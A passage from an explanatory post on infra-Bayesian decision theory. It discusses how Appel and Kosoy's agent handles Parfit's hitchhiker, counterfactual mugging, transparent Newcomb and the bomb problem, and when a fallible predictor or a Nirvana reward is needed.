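A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked whether this is just an evidential agent that assigns zero probability to wrong forecasts. The two agents make the same choice here, but they differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent that has seen heads refuses to pay. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Appel and Kosoy prove that their agent chooses the same policy as an updateless agent if it knows how its environment depends on its policy and if changes to its behavior in the very distant future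 have little effect now. Their agent can also update on what it sees without abandoning its plan, because it keeps track of what the policy earns in the cases that the observation rules out.

The original device gives the agent no reason to prefer paying in Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Suppose the agent would pay, but Murphy chooses the environment where the driver forecasts that it will refuse. The driver leaves the agent in the desert, so it never gets the chance to prove her wrong and enter Nirvana. Its worst case is death, the same as for an agent that would refuse.

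An error rate fixes this. Suppose the driver picks up everyone one time in 10,000. If the forecast is "refuses", an agent that would pay now has a small chance of reaching the city and contradicting it. One ten-thousandth of an infinite reward is still infinite, so Murphy has to choose the forecast "pays" for that agent. The policy of paying is then worth −$1,000 and the policy of refusing −$999,900, as in Leong's version.

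A finite reward may be too small. For Murphy to avoid the wrong forecast, a reward of N dollars must satisfy

0.0001 × N − 0.9999 × $1,000,000 > −$1,000,

so N has to be more than about $10 billion. With an error rate of one in 10²⁴, it would have to be about 10³⁰ dollars. Appel and Kosoy find a finite Nirvana mathematically cleaner, but it can't handle every case in which the agent has only a tiny chance of contradicting the forecast, or could do so only in the far future.

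They also explain which problems need the predictor to be fallible. An agent may accept a loss in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise. A wrong forecast then puts it in that situation, where it can contradict the forecast, so a perfect predictor causes no difficulty. But if the agent accepts a loss in a *good* situation to make that situation possible, a wrong forecast keeps it out. Applied to the cases discussed so far, this gives:

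| Problem | Wrong forecast | What happens to the agent | Does an error rate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | A refuser will pay | It receives the demand | No |
| MacAskill's bomb | A Left-taker will take Right | It sees the bomb | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | A payer will refuse | The predictor still asks it for money after heads | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | A payer will refuse | It stays in the desert | Yes |
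| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | A one-boxer will two-box | It finds the large box empty | Yes |

Even in the last two problems, the predictor doesn't need a real error rate. Appel and Kosoy can treat the agent's chance of contradicting the predictor as infinitesimal and still count Nirvana as infinitely good. Alternatively, the agent can explore in a way that the predictor can foresee. If a coin will reverse the hitchhiker's intended action, a driver who expects it to intend to refuse will take it to the city, because she expects the coin to make it pay. If it then intends to pay, she was wrong about its intention, even though the coin makes it refuse.

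This method doesn't settle the argument about the bomb. If the predictor misplaces it once in 10²⁴ cases, that error is part of every environment Murphy can choose. An agent that takes Left burns in those cases, as in the policy calculation, and still prefers Left unless its life is worth more than about 10²⁶ dollars. Appel and Kosoy also call their survey of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because they assume the agent already has the right description of each problem and don't ask whether it could learn one.
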